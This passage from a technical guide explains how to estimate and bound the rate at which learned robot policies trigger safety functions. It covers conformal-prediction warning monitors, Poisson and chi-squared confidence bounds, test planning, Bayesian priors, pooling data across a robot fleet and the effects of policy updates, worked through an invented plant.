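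Reports of contacts and injuries reveal the most important misses, but too few to estimate a rate. If one missed demand in 50 leads to contact with a person, a month with five misses has a 90% chance of producing no report. Reports are also a poor second list for capture–recapture, because people are more likely to report incidents that are already in the log. An arm that has just stopped draws attention to whatever happened. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of Norwegian registers, describes a similar influence between sources. When the police and the labour inspectorate hear of a death at work, the doctor who examines the body probably does too. Every report of contact without a matching stop is still worth investigating, because it may reveal a type of event that the scanner can't detect.

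### Warnings with a limit on the miss rate

Engineers can build a monitor that limits the miss share from the start, instead of measuring it for an existing function. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) do this in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, with a four-step statistical method that needs only a few examples of unsafe behaviour.

1. A person watches runs of the policy, often in simulation, and ends each one when it becomes unsafe. The robot's states at those moments are the N recorded errors.
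2. For each recorded error, a program computes the distance to the most similar other one.
3. The program sorts these distances and takes the k-th smallest as its threshold, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up and ε is the highest acceptable miss rate.
4. In operation, the monitor gives a warning whenever the robot's state comes within that threshold of any recorded error.

If the next error comes from the same distribution as the recorded errors, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance that it is too far from all of them to trigger a warning is therefore at most ε. This holds for any measure of distance, and a poor one leads to false alarms rather than extra misses. The number of recorded errors limits how small ε can be. With 25, it can be no lower than 1 in 26, or 3.8%. If a share β of all runs becomes unsafe, at most ε × β of all runs become unsafe without a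 warning.

Feldman and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone that had no information about the obstacles in its room and crashed in 52% of flights. With 25 recorded crashes and ε set to 20%, the bound on crashes without a warning is about 10% of flights. None of the 50 test flights with the warning system crashed. They also tested a learned policy that steered a simulated drone through a gate using camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 flights and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. Over 20 random divisions of these flights into training and test data, the average share of stopped flights without a warning stayed below ε.

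In a plant, such a monitor could run silently beside the scanner. If ε were 5% and reviewers confirmed 38 of the runs with warnings as unsafe, the expected number of unsafe runs would be at most about 40. The monitor could not intervene during this test, since a stop would hide whether the run would have become unsafe. The limit applies only on average over possible sets of examples. "Unsafe" means whatever the person watching would have stopped, so the guarantee doesn't cover hazards that this person can't see on the screen.

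The main weakness, as with staged intrusions, is errors of a kind absent from the examples. In one experiment, all the examples were recorded crashes from flights that started in one half of the room. The miss rate rose steeply as more test flights started in the other half. When a quarter of the examples came from that other half, the miss rate stayed near the intended 5%. The theory also gives an upper limit on the miss rate in such cases, but the limit is loose for small shifts. If a tenth of errors are of a kind absent from the examples, the guaranteed limit rises from 5% to about 23%.

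Acting on the warnings can cause new kinds of error. When Feldman and colleagues made the drone's planner avoid every state that would have triggered a warning, the crash rate fell only from 52% to 32%, and the remaining crashes clustered at the corners of obstacles. When the drone instead switched to a backup controller that steered towards earlier safe flights, it crashed in 14% of flights. The guarantee covers the original policy only up to the first warning, so engineers have to measure the miss rate again for whatever the robot does afterwards.

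## How much operating time is needed to bound the rate

The 40 policy demands in the invented log give a rate of 20 per 1,000 policy hours, but chance affects the count. A policy with a true rate of 25 per 1,000 hours would average 50 demands a month, but would cause 40 or fewer in about one month in twelve. An analyst can allow for this by reporting an upper confidence bound, roughly the highest rate still consistent with the log. If demands follow a Poisson process, this bound can be calculated exactly from just the number of demands and the number of hours.

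### Logs with no demands

The speed limit in the invented plant did not trip once during the month, but the policy may still exceed it now and then. If the true rate were 1 trip per 1,000 hours, the chance of seeing none in 2,000 hours would be e^(−2), or 14%, so such a month would be unremarkable. At 2 per 1,000 hours, the chance would be only 1.8%. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which it is exactly 5%:

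exp(−λT) = 0.05, which gives λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ T = 3.0 ÷ T.

If robots log 2,000 policy hours in a month without an overspeed trip, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound of 3/2,000, or 1.5 trips per 1,000 hours. A second month with the same number of hours and no trips would halve the bound.

### Logs with one or more demands

For a log with n demands, the bound is the rate at which n or fewer demands would have a 5% chance. Adding up the Poisson probabilities gives

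e^(−λT) × [1 + λT + (λT)²/2 + … + (λT)ⁿ/n!] = 0.05.

With n = 0, only the 1 remains in the brackets and the equation is the one above. For larger n, there is a shortcut. Seeing at most n demands in T hours is the same as waiting longer than T for demand number n + 1. In a Poisson process, that waiting time multiplied by 2λ follows a chi-squared distribution, a standard curve whose shape depends on a number called the degrees of freedom, here 2n + 2. The upper bound is therefore

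χ²(0.95; 2n + 2) ÷ (2T),

where χ²(0.95; 2n + 2) is the value that such a quantity stays below 95% of the time. In Excel the formula is CHISQ.INV(0.95, 2*n+2)/(2*T).

The upper bound on the rate is half the chi-squared value divided by T. Half the chi-squared value is 3.00 for no demands, 4.74 for one, 7.75 for three and 16.96 for ten. For the 40 policy demands in the invented log it is 52.1, which gives an upper bound of 26.0 demands per 1,000 hours.

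### What 95% confidence means

The 95% means that if the plant repeated the month many times with the same policy and calculated a new bound each time, the bound would fall below the true rate in at most 5% of the repetitions. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains the 95% using a test without failures. If the true rate were above the claimed limit, the chance of seeing no failures would have been at most 5%.

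The chance that a 95% upper bound falls below the true rate can be less than 5%, because demands come in whole numbers. With 1,000 hours of operation, the lowest possible bound is 3.0 per 1,000 hours, so the bound is never too low for a policy with a true rate of 2 per 1,000 hours. For a policy with a true rate of 3.5, the bound is too low only if the log contains no demands, which happens 3% of the time.

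The bound does not mean there is a 95% probability that this policy's rate is below 26.0. Calculating that probability would require an assumption about which rates were likely before the month began, and the calculation of the bound doesn't include one.

The 95% confidence level also doesn't cover mistakes in the count or the hours. If each of the ten operator takeovers had prevented a demand, the count for unattended operation would be 50 and the bound would be 31.6. Demands that the scanner missed would raise it further. The formula also assumes that all ten robots have the same rate and that the plant fixed the length of the test in advance. If a team checks the log every week and stops as soon as the bound is low enough, the bound will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

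### Hours needed for a given limit

Solving the formula for operating time gives the number of hours needed to show that a rate is below a chosen limit. The examples here use limits of one demand per 1,000 policy hours and one per 8,760, the number of hours in a year.

| Demands seen | Hours to show at most 1 per 1,000 | Hours to show at most 1 per 8,760 | Time for the invented plant to show 1 per 8,760 |
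|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 26,200 | 13 months |
| 1 | 4,740 | 41,600 | 21 months |
| 3 | 7,750 | 67,900 | 34 months |
| 10 | 17,000 | 148,600 | 6 years |

The last column assumes that the ten robots keep logging a combined 2,000 policy hours a month. If the policy in the invented log really has a rate of about 20 per 1,000 hours, no amount of operating time will show that it is under either limit. The table applies to a much better policy, or to a rarer type of demand such as the overspeed trips.

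A limit of "one a year" needs a definition before anyone plans a test. Each robot in the plant works about 2,400 policy hours in a calendar year. If the limit is one demand per robot per calendar year, it equals one per 2,400 policy hours, and about 7,200 hours without a demand are enough to show that the rate is below it. The plant would accumulate those hours in under four months instead of 13.

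Some plants may find it easier to set a limit per shift and convert it to an hourly rate. *Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from the US Defense Department's operational testing office (DOT&E), makes this kind of conversion for a howitzer that must complete an 18-hour mission without failure 75% of the time. If the failure rate is constant, that is the same as an average of 62.5 hours between failures. If a plant wants 95% of eight-hour shifts to pass without a policy demand, the same formula gives a limit of 6.4 demands per 1,000 hours, and 470 policy hours with no demand would be enough to show that the policy meets it.

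### Why rare demands take so long to measure

An upper bound shows only that the rate is not too high. Measuring the rate itself takes longer, and the precision depends on how many demands the log contains. If demands follow a Poisson process, the standard deviation of their count is the square root of its average, so the relative error after n demands is about 1/√n, or 16% for 40 demands. Halving the error takes four times as many demands, and so four times as many hours.

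The upper bound also gets closer to the estimated rate as operating time increases. If the invented log covered only 500 hours and contained ten demands, the estimated rate would still be 20 per 1,000 hours, but the bound would be 33.9 instead of 26.0. With 100 demands in 5,000 hours, the bound would be 23.6.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report on self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, gives a formula for planning how much data to collect. Estimating a rate to within a fraction δ with 95% confidence requires observing about (1.96 ÷ δ)² events. A precision of 20% therefore takes about 96 events whether the rate is high or low, but collecting them takes much longer when the rate is low.

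| True rate | Policy hours for 96 demands | Time for the invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per 1,000 hours | 4,800 | 2.4 months |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 96,000 | 4 years |
| 1 per 8,760 hours | 841,000 | 35 years |

A plant with a good policy will therefore usually be able to establish only an upper bound on the rate. That is usually enough to decide whether to accept the policy, because if the limit is 1 activation per 1,000 hours, the decision rarely depends on whether the rate is 0.1 or 0.2.

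### The chance that a good policy passes

Suppose the plant will accept a new policy if it runs for 3,000 hours without a demand, which shows a rate of at most 1 per 1,000 hours. If the policy's true rate is half that limit, it causes 1.5 demands on average in 3,000 hours. The chance of no demands is e^(−1.5), or 22%, so the plant would probably reject the policy even though it meets the limit.

Test planners consider two risks, which DOT&E's guidance calls consumer risk, the probability that a bad system passes, and producer risk, the probability that a good one fails. The 95% confidence level limits only consumer risk. Producer risk depends on the system's true reliability, so the guidance recommends drawing an operating characteristic curve, which plots the chance of passing against that reliability. A policy needs a true demand rate of about one-thirteenth of the limit to have an 80%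 chance of passing a 3,000-hour zero-demand test.

A policy whose rate is below the limit is more likely to pass a longer test that allows some demands than a shorter one that allows none. Each test below has a 5% chance of passing a policy whose rate is at the limit of 1 per 1,000 hours.

| Demands allowed | Policy hours | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
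|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% | over 99% |
| 12 | 19,400 | 82% | over 99% |

If the plant expects the policy's demand rate to be half the limit, it needs more than six times the hours of the zero-demand test for a reasonable chance of passing. If it expects a tenth of the limit, a test that allows one demand is enough. The plant has to choose the row before the test begins. If it starts with the 3,000-hour test, sees one demand and then extends the test to 4,740 hours, the chance of accepting a policy whose rate is at the limit rises from 5% to 7.6%.

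DOT&E has no default for either risk and leaves the choice to each programme. For a robot policy, the right balance depends on the consequences of each error. Accepting a bad policy means more stops and more reliance on a safety function that could have an undiscovered flaw, while rejecting a good one may keep a worse policy in service.

### Adding evidence from before the test

A Bayesian analysis can say how probable it is that the rate is below a limit, which is what a manager usually wants to know. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes about λ before seeing the log. The most convenient choice is a gamma distribution with two parameters, a and b, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). The probability of seeing n demands in T hours is proportional to λⁿ × e^(−λT). Multiplying the two gives another gamma distribution, with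 parameters a + n and b + T. The prior therefore has the same effect as an earlier log with a demands in b hours, and the average of the combined distribution is

(a + n) ÷ (b + T).

A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handbook on parameter estimation gives three 90% intervals for the event rate in an example with one event in 4.89 reactor-years.

| Method | Events per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Classical, no prior | 0.010 to 0.97 |
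| Jeffreys prior | 0.036 to 0.80 |
| Prior from the whole industry | 0.038 to 0.36 |

A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, so the classical upper end is the 95% bound for one event, 4.74 ÷ 4.89 per reactor-year. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for adding as little information as possible, is equivalent to half an event in zero operating time. The industry prior uses experience from other reactors and cuts the upper end by almost two-thirds. A gamma prior worth about 1.5 events in 10.6 reactor-years would have this effect. Its operating time is about twice the plant's own, so the narrow interval mostly reflects data from other plants.

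The choice of prior hardly matters when there are many demands, but it matters a great deal when there are none. For the 40 policy demands in the invented log, the Jeffreys prior gives an upper bound of 25.8 per 1,000 hours, compared with 26.0 for the classical method. For overspeed trips, of which the log has none, the Jeffreys prior gives 0.96 per 1,000 hours and the classical method gives 1.5. If the plant's limit were 1 per 1,000 hours, the same log would pass with the Jeffreys prior and fail with the classical method.

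Zhao and colleagues warn that a distribution chosen for mathematical convenience usually contains more assumptions than the analyst can justify. These assumptions do little harm when there are plenty of data, but with few or no failures the conclusion can depend heavily on them.

DOT&E's guidance has a more extreme case, in which a Bayesian test allows one failure in 2,940 miles and the classical test allows one in 7,780. Both have a consumer risk of 10%, but the producer risk is 5% for the Bayesian test and 58% for the classical one. The classical figures are consistent with a requirement of 2,000 miles between failures and a vehicle that averages 4,000. By the Poisson formula, a vehicle that only just misses the 2,000-mile requirement would pass the shorter test 57% of the time. The Bayesian 10% can be right only if the prior makes such vehicles unlikely, so it is not a limit on how often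 a bad vehicle would pass.

### When a prior is defensible

Suppose the new policy caused ten demands in 20,000 hours of simulation. If the plant counts a simulated hour as equal to a real one, the upper limit on the demand rate is 0.79 per 1,000 hours, and the policy meets the limit of 1 per 1,000 hours without any real operating time. If the plant gives the simulation a tenth of that weight, the prior is equivalent to one demand in 2,000 hours, and the policy needs another 1,000 real hours without a demand. If the plant gives the simulation no weight, the policy needs 3,000 real hours without a demand.

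A bad policy is much more likely to pass the shorter test. If the simulator leaves out slippery parts and the true rate is 2 demands per 1,000 hours, the policy has a 14% chance of getting through 1,000 hours without a demand, and about a 0.25% chance of getting through 3,000.

The weight of a simulated hour should come from a comparison with real operation. If the plant has run several earlier policies both in the simulator and on the floor, it can compare the two rates for each policy and make the prior at least wide enough to cover the differences. Without such a comparison, a weight of a tenth is a guess. The simulator also has to produce the type of demand in question. A simulator that models joint speeds well and has no people in it may support a prior for overspeed trips, but not for the protective stop.

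Data from an earlier robot are easier to defend if that robot ran the same version of the policy on a similar task, with similar protective fields and foot traffic. The analyst must also have counted its demands by the same rules. DOT&E likewise requires failures in development tests to be scored by the same methods as those in operational tests. It also wants the test plan to state the conditions for accepting outside data, and advises against pooling and averaging the results of different tests. Unlike a simple pool, a prior can be widened to allow for differences between robots.

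Operating time from an earlier version of the policy is weaker evidence, because the update may have changed the rate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) mentions recent methods that use operation from before a change, assuming the change was an improvement. With a retrained robot policy, the plant often wants to check that very assumption.

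Conservative Bayesian inference, a more cautious method from Zhao and colleagues, needs only a partial prior. The analyst states only what there is evidence for, such as "80% confident that the rate is at most 0.1 per 1,000 hours". Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence.

For a log with no demands, the worst case is simple. It puts the 80% at exactly 0.1 per 1,000 hours and the other 20% just above the limit of 1. After T hours, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is

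0.8 × e^(−0.0001T) ÷ [0.8 × e^(−0.0001T) + 0.2 × e^(−0.001T)].

This reaches 95% after 1,730 hours. If the robot causes one demand, the analyst also has to state the lowest rate any policy could achieve, because parts and grippers sometimes fail. With an invented lowest rate of 0.01 per 1,000 hours, the method gives these times.

| Confidence before the test | Hours needed with no demand | Hours needed with one demand |
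|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 | 7,630 |
| 80% | 1,730 | 6,230 |
| 90% | 830 | 5,410 |
| 95% | 0 | 4,650 |
| Classical bound | 3,000 | 4,740 |

Prior confidence in the policy greatly reduces the operating time needed, as long as no demands occur. After one demand, most of that advantage is gone, because in the worst case good policies almost never cause a demand, so the one observed almost certainly came from a bad policy. With 80% prior confidence, the plant would then need more operating time than with the classical bound. This is arguably too pessimistic, but it keeps operators from explaining away a demand because they were already confident in the policy.

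The method can't justify the starting figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the share of similar systems that turned out to be as good as expected after similar checks, with some caution about the quality of that record. If eight of a plant's last ten policies lived up to their simulation results, the plant could claim about 80% at most, and ten policies are too few to support 95%. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by one of Zhao's co-authors, similarly says that confidence in a car after a period of safe driving depends heavily on the confidence held beforehand, and that strong claims are still hard to prove.

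### Why this is easier than proving a car safe

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-event rule to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars had no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

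Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that self-driving cars were 20% safer than people would take 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of success and 11 billion for an 80% chance. The same fleet would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. They concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them before release.

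A decade later, Waymo has driven almost the first of these distances, though mostly by operating a taxi service. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its published rates imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, where average human drivers would have had about 58. With three events, the exact upper bound on the rate is 7.75 ÷ 271.3, or 0.029 per million miles, far below the human benchmark of 0.21. But Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result. Even with no deaths, the distance would be slightly short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, and a fleet with half the human death rate would have less than a one in four chance of driving that far without a death.

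Demands on a robot's safety functions are far more common than driving deaths. At 25 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is one death in about 3.7 million hours. The hypothetical policy causes a demand every 50 hours, roughly 70,000 times as often. The plant estimated its demand rate to within about 30% in a month, but it would need about 460 years to show that its robots kill people no more often per hour than those drivers do.

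A low demand rate can't replace that proof. Zhao and colleagues discuss a similar shortcut for self-driving cars, which is to extrapolate the falling rate of disengagements (when a human driver takes over). They consider such forecasts useful for planning but unsuitable as a direct basis for safety decisions. A robot policy could likewise halve its demands by avoiding harmless contact with the edge of the protective field, while still swinging dangerously towards people as often as before.

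The robot's position is better because its safety function is a simple device, separate from the policy, that engineers can verify by conventional means. Operating hours are then needed only to estimate how often the policy relies on that device, and a few thousand can be enough. Zhao and colleagues hope for something similar in cars, where a simple subsystem that brings the vehicle to a safe stop might not need machine learning.

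## Combining data from different robots, sites and tasks

One robot in the invented plant would need 15 months to log 3,000 policy hours, but ten together need only about six weeks. Operators therefore like to add up fleet hours. The upper bound of 26.0 policy demands per 1,000 hours came from such a total, which treats the fleet as one robot that worked for 2,000 hours. This is safe if all ten robots have the same demand rate and their demands are independent, so that one demand doesn't make another more likely on any robot.

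Copies of the same policy can easily trigger safety functions at different rates because their working conditions differ. The camera in one cell may get glare from the afternoon sun, while another cell may handle longer parts or stand beside a busy aisle.

Copies of a policy also share its weaknesses, so their demands may not be independent. If a supplier starts wrapping parts in a shiny film that the policy never saw in training, all ten arms may swing too wide on the same morning. The 30 demands that follow would be evidence of a single problem. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation can make robot trials correlated.

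Equipment faults can also affect several robots at once. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a training run in which 96 robots shared one policy. The researchers recorded 30 faults on 22 robots. One cause, a lack of computer memory, stopped four robots within two minutes of each other. When the researchers grouped faults that began within two minutes of each other, the 30 faults became 19 events. Merging repeated triggers on each robot separately would not have found these groups.

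Shared weaknesses matter most when a log has no demands. A fleet of 450 robots like those in the invented plant would log 3,000 policy hours in a day, and a day without a demand would give an upper bound of 1 per 1,000 hours on the demand rate. But suppose something like the shiny film turns up once a month on average and causes three demands on every robot. The long-run rate is then at least 15 per 1,000 hours, yet a one-day test has a 97% chance of missing the problem, no matter how many robots it includes.

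### How much one policy's results vary

Published comparisons across robots and sites mostly measure task success, not demands on a safety function. They still give some idea of how much a policy's behaviour depends on the robot, site and task.

In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested policies at 124 sites, including homes, libraries and factories. Those trials can't isolate the effect of a site, because each of the 5,699 comparisons used a different task. In a more controlled part of the study, they fine-tuned five vision-language-action models on 100 demonstrations per task and planned 25 trials of each model on each task. On one type of arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in every trial but never put a marker in its holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but put the marker in its holder in 22 trials.

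The evaluators also stopped two tests on a two-armed robot for safety reasons. They ended LingBot-VLA v2's drawer test after one trial and a third model's microwave test after nine, although the third model had a 72% success rate at sweeping with a dustpan. These stops are closer to safety demands than success rates are, and they suggest that hours spent on one task may be poor evidence about another.

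Differences between robots can be small when the task and hardware stay the same. *Learning from Fleet Experience* tested its policies on two robots that had supplied no training data, with 60 trials on each. The main results contain 54 pairs of success rates for the two robots. Only four pairs differ significantly at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce two or three. In one of the widest gaps, a phone-charging policy succeeded 43 times on one robot and 28 times on the other, which would happen only about 0.5% of the time if the robots were equivalent. Robots in the 96-robot training run seem to have varied more, as two succeeded in most of their attempts and two others failed in most of theirs.

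*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) reports comparable results from a second copy of its test station, which a newcomer built with an identical light box, cameras and arm. That comparison used only tasks with high success rates at the original station, and few factories could control their lighting so closely. According to *RoboChallenge* (2025), the measured success rate can vary from 0% to 100% between runs with the same model, task and props, partly because testers prepare and place the objects differently. Differences in how people load trays in a plant may have a similar effect.

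### Testing for a common rate

An analyst can check for unequal rates by comparing each robot's count with the count expected if all robots had the same rate. Idaho National Laboratory's *Pooling*, a help page for software that analyses reliability data, describes the chi-squared test for this. The expected count eᵢ for robot i is the fleet's overall rate times that robot's hours. With nᵢ as the observed count,

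X² = Σ (nᵢ − eᵢ)² ÷ eᵢ.

If the rates are equal, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of robots. A large X² is evidence against a common rate. The signed square root of each robot's term in X² is called its Pearson residual, and the robots that deviate most have the largest residuals in absolute value.

In the invented plant, each robot worked 200 policy hours, so each should have about four of the 40 demands.

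| Demands | Robots with this count | Expected | Pearson residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | +1.0 |
| 14 | 1 | 4 | +5.0 |

X² is 32 on nine degrees of freedom. If all the robots had the same rate, X² would exceed 16.9 in 5% of months and 32 in about 0.02%, so the engineers can reject the hypothesis of a common rate. The robot with 14 demands contributes 25 of the 32.

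Without that robot, X² is 5.85 on eight degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.66), which is consistent with the other nine having the same rate. Those nine average 14.4 demands per 1,000 hours and the tenth has 70, so the fleet average of 20 is too high for the nine as a group and much too low for the tenth.

Dropping the highest count after seeing it makes almost any fleet look more uniform, so the engineers should also check whether the outlier could have arisen by chance. If 40 demands were spread at random over ten robots with the same demand rate, the probability that at least one would get 14 or more is about 0.02%.

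A p-value above 5% doesn't show that rates are equal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook applies the test to five plants that had eight events in 22.5 years. The test doesn't reject a common rate (X² = 7.92 on four degrees of freedom, p ≈ 0.09). But with eight events it can detect only very large differences, and the chi-squared approximation is rough at such small counts. Idaho National Laboratory's software warns users when any expected count is below 1. In the invented plant, if one robot had twice the rate of the other nine, the test would reject a common rate in only about one month in seven.

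The handbook therefore advises analysts to look for engineering reasons why rates might differ, and not to rely on the p-value alone. For example, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-Anchored Policies*, ran one object-picking policy on four types of robot. It succeeded 83% of the time on two of them and 70% on the UR3e, a small Universal Robots arm. The stated uncertainty for the UR3e is 15 percentage points, so the gap could be chance. But Cui and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the arm's particularly short forward reach, which is a reason to keep its data separate regardless of the p-value.

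An engineering reason may also suggest a better denominator. Suppose the tenth robot in the invented plant stands beside an aisle and encounters people five times as often as each of the others. If demands were proportional to encounters, we would expect it to have about 14.3 of the 40 demands, and it had 14. X² for the whole fleet falls to 5.9 on nine degrees of freedom. The engineers could then combine data from all ten robots to estimate a rate per encounter, though not a rate per hour.

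Comparing robots can't reveal a problem that affects all of them equally. If the shiny film had caused three demands on every robot in one morning, all ten counts would have risen by the same amount. So the engineers should also run the test by day. With 40 demands in 30 days, the expected count is only 1.3 per day, so they may prefer to group the days into weeks.

### Matching the method to the question

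Once the test has rejected a common rate, the right upper figure depends on which robots the question is about.

| Question about the demand rate | Method | Upper figure per 1,000 policy hours |
|---|---|---|
| What is the average for these ten robots? | Exact Poisson bound on the total | 26.0 |
| What would a larger fleet of similar robots average? | Bound widened for extra variation, or resampling by robot | About 30 |
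| How high is the worst robot's rate? | Separate bounds | 109 to 134 |
| How high might a new robot's rate be? | Gamma–Poisson model | 42 to 51 |

Independent Poisson counts add up to another Poisson count even when their rates differ. So if each robot's demands are independent, the bound of 26.0 still holds for the average of these ten robots under that month's conditions, but it doesn't apply to each robot individually.

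If demands come in bursts, the bound is too low even for the average, because the 40 demands contain less independent information than the formula assumes. The test can't distinguish a robot whose rate is always high from one that had a single burst. If the tenth robot's 14 demands are spread over the month, the layout of its cell is a likely cause. If 11 of them came within two hours, a bad batch of parts may be the cause.

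### The average of a larger fleet

A plant predicting the average for a larger fleet has to allow for chance in which robots it observed. The simplest way is to measure how much more the counts vary than they would under a Poisson process. Dividing X² by its degrees of freedom gives 32 ÷ 9, or 3.6. A value near 1 would mean no extra variation. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) uses a similar ratio to compare repeated tests of robot policies.

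The standard error of the fleet's rate is √40 ÷ 2,000, or 3.2 per 1,000 hours. The engineers multiply it by the square root of 3.6, which gives 6.0, and the 95% upper bound becomes

20 + 1.645 × 6.0 = 29.8 per 1,000 hours.

The 40 demands carry about as much information as 11 independent ones. The ratio of 3.6 is uncertain because it is estimated from only ten robots. Using Student's t distribution to account for this means replacing 1.645 with 1.833, which raises the bound to 30.9.

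Resampling, also called the bootstrap, gives a similar answer without a formula for the variation. A program draws ten robots at random, with replacement, from the ten in the log and averages their rates. It repeats this several thousand times and takes the value that 95% of the averages stay below, which is also about 30. The result depends heavily on the tenth robot. About 35% of the samples don't include it, and their averages are near 14.

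The program should draw units that match the source of the dependence. Drawing whole robots keeps each robot's bursts together, but treats the robots as independent. To allow for problems that affect every robot at once, the program can draw whole days and keep all ten robots' counts for each day. Drawing days doesn't allow for chance in which robots the plant observed, so if both problems are present, the program needs to vary both robots and days.

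*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robots do a series of jobs without a reset, has the same difficulty. Each job starts from the state that earlier jobs left behind, so the paper recommends using the whole run, not the job, as the unit for statistics. It also cautions that methods that account for such groups can be unreliable when there are few groups. Ten robots would be a small number of groups and two sites a much smaller one, and logging more hours at each would not increase either number.

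### The worst robot

A fleet average is of little use to a worker beside the tenth robot. If the plant's limit were 30 demands per 1,000 hours, the fleet would meet it with an upper bound of 26.0, even though the tenth robot had a rate of 70.

Estimating a separate rate for each robot avoids this problem because it assumes nothing about how the robots are related. The exact 95% bound for the tenth robot is 109 per 1,000 hours. But each robot has only a tenth of the data, so the bounds are loose. For example, the robot with one demand has a bound of 23.7, almost five times its estimated rate of 5.

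Calculating ten bounds and then looking at the highest is also a problem, because each has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low can reach 40%. To be 95% confident that all ten hold, the engineers can calculate each at 99.5% confidence, which raises the tenth robot's bound to 134.

### A new robot or site

A hierarchical model is a compromise between one shared rate and ten unrelated ones. In the gamma–Poisson version, each robot has its own rate, the rates follow a gamma distribution, and each robot's demands follow a Poisson process. The gamma distribution again serves as a prior, but the analyst fits its parameters a and b to the fleet's own counts.

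The best fit by maximum likelihood is about a = 3 and b = 150 hours, so the rest of the fleet counts as roughly three demands in 150 hours of extra evidence about each robot. A robot with n demands in 200 hours then has an estimated rate of

(3 + n) ÷ (150 + 200).

This raises the estimate for the robot with one demand from 5 to 11 per 1,000 hours and lowers the tenth robot's from 70 to 49. Moving extreme estimates towards the average makes sense when they are partly due to chance. It makes less sense if the engineers find that a lamp in the tenth cell blinds the camera, because data from nine cells without such a lamp are of little use for estimating the rate in that one.

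Under this fit, one new robot in 20 would have a rate above 42 per 1,000 hours. But ten robots are too few to estimate the spread well. Choosing a and b to match the average and variance of the counts instead gives a = 1.6 and b = 78 hours, which raises the figure to 51. Both figures ignore the uncertainty in a and b. The shape of the distribution is also doubtful, since nine similar robots and one outlier look more like two groups than one smooth distribution. If half the robots in a new building resembled the outlier, the average rate there would be about 42 per 1,000 hours, not 20.

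The ten robots also share a building, so their differences show only how much cells vary within one plant. A second plant may have different lighting, shifts and suppliers, which would affect every robot there. To estimate the variation between plants, the operator needs data from several plants and a model that adds a level for plants above the level for robots.

We can estimate how many plants this might take by ranking their rates. If a new plant is similar in kind to the k plants already observed, the chance that it has the highest rate is 1 in k + 1. The operator would need 19 plants before that chance fell to 5%. Few operators have that many, so a new plant's own log soon becomes the better evidence. Even for a new robot in the same building, the model's prior carries only as much information as 150 policy hours of data, which the robot would log in about three weeks.

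## Policy updates and other changes in the rate

A demand rate describes one version of a policy under one set of conditions. A reviewer can see which lines of code an ordinary software update changed, but retraining adjusts weights throughout a network, and nobody can tell from the new weights which movements will differ. Extra training on small parts, for example, might change how the arm swings a long one. In principle, a retrained policy is therefore a new source of demands, and the invented log's 40 demands in 2,000 hours are evidence about the old version only.

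The evidence about the safety function itself survives the update, because its hardware is the same as before.

### Changes without an update

The rate can also change while the policy stays the same. A new product may be longer, shinier or more slippery than anything in the training data. New operators may take over from the policy earlier or later than the previous ones did, and a change to the protective field alters how many of the arm's movements trigger it. As people get used to the robot, they may walk closer to the arm, which raises the number of encounters, or learn where it stops and avoid that spot, which lowers the number. Evidence on how people adapt to robots running learned policies is scarce, so a plant should count encounters rather than assume they will rise or fall.

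Software engineers face this problem when they reuse a program in a new setting. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused an inertial platform from Ariane 4. Engineers wrongly believed that the new rocket would not subject the platform to harsher conditions than the old one had. A policy that has worked for a year on one product line is in a similar position when the plant moves it to another.

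To separate these causes later, the plant has to record the conditions along with each demand.

| What to log | Why |
|---|---|
| Policy version, including camera calibration and any settings that affect its motion | Separates the evidence for each version |
| Task, written instruction and type of part | Shows whether a new product caused the change |
| Field dimensions, speed and force limits, restart rule | Shows whether the safety function became easier to trigger |
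| Robot, gripper and cell | Shows whether one cell accounts for the change |
| Shift and number of encounters | Separates busier aisles from worse behaviour |

The policy hours need the same labels. If the plant knows that nine demands involved long parts but not how many hours the robots spent on long parts, it can't calculate the demand rate for long parts.

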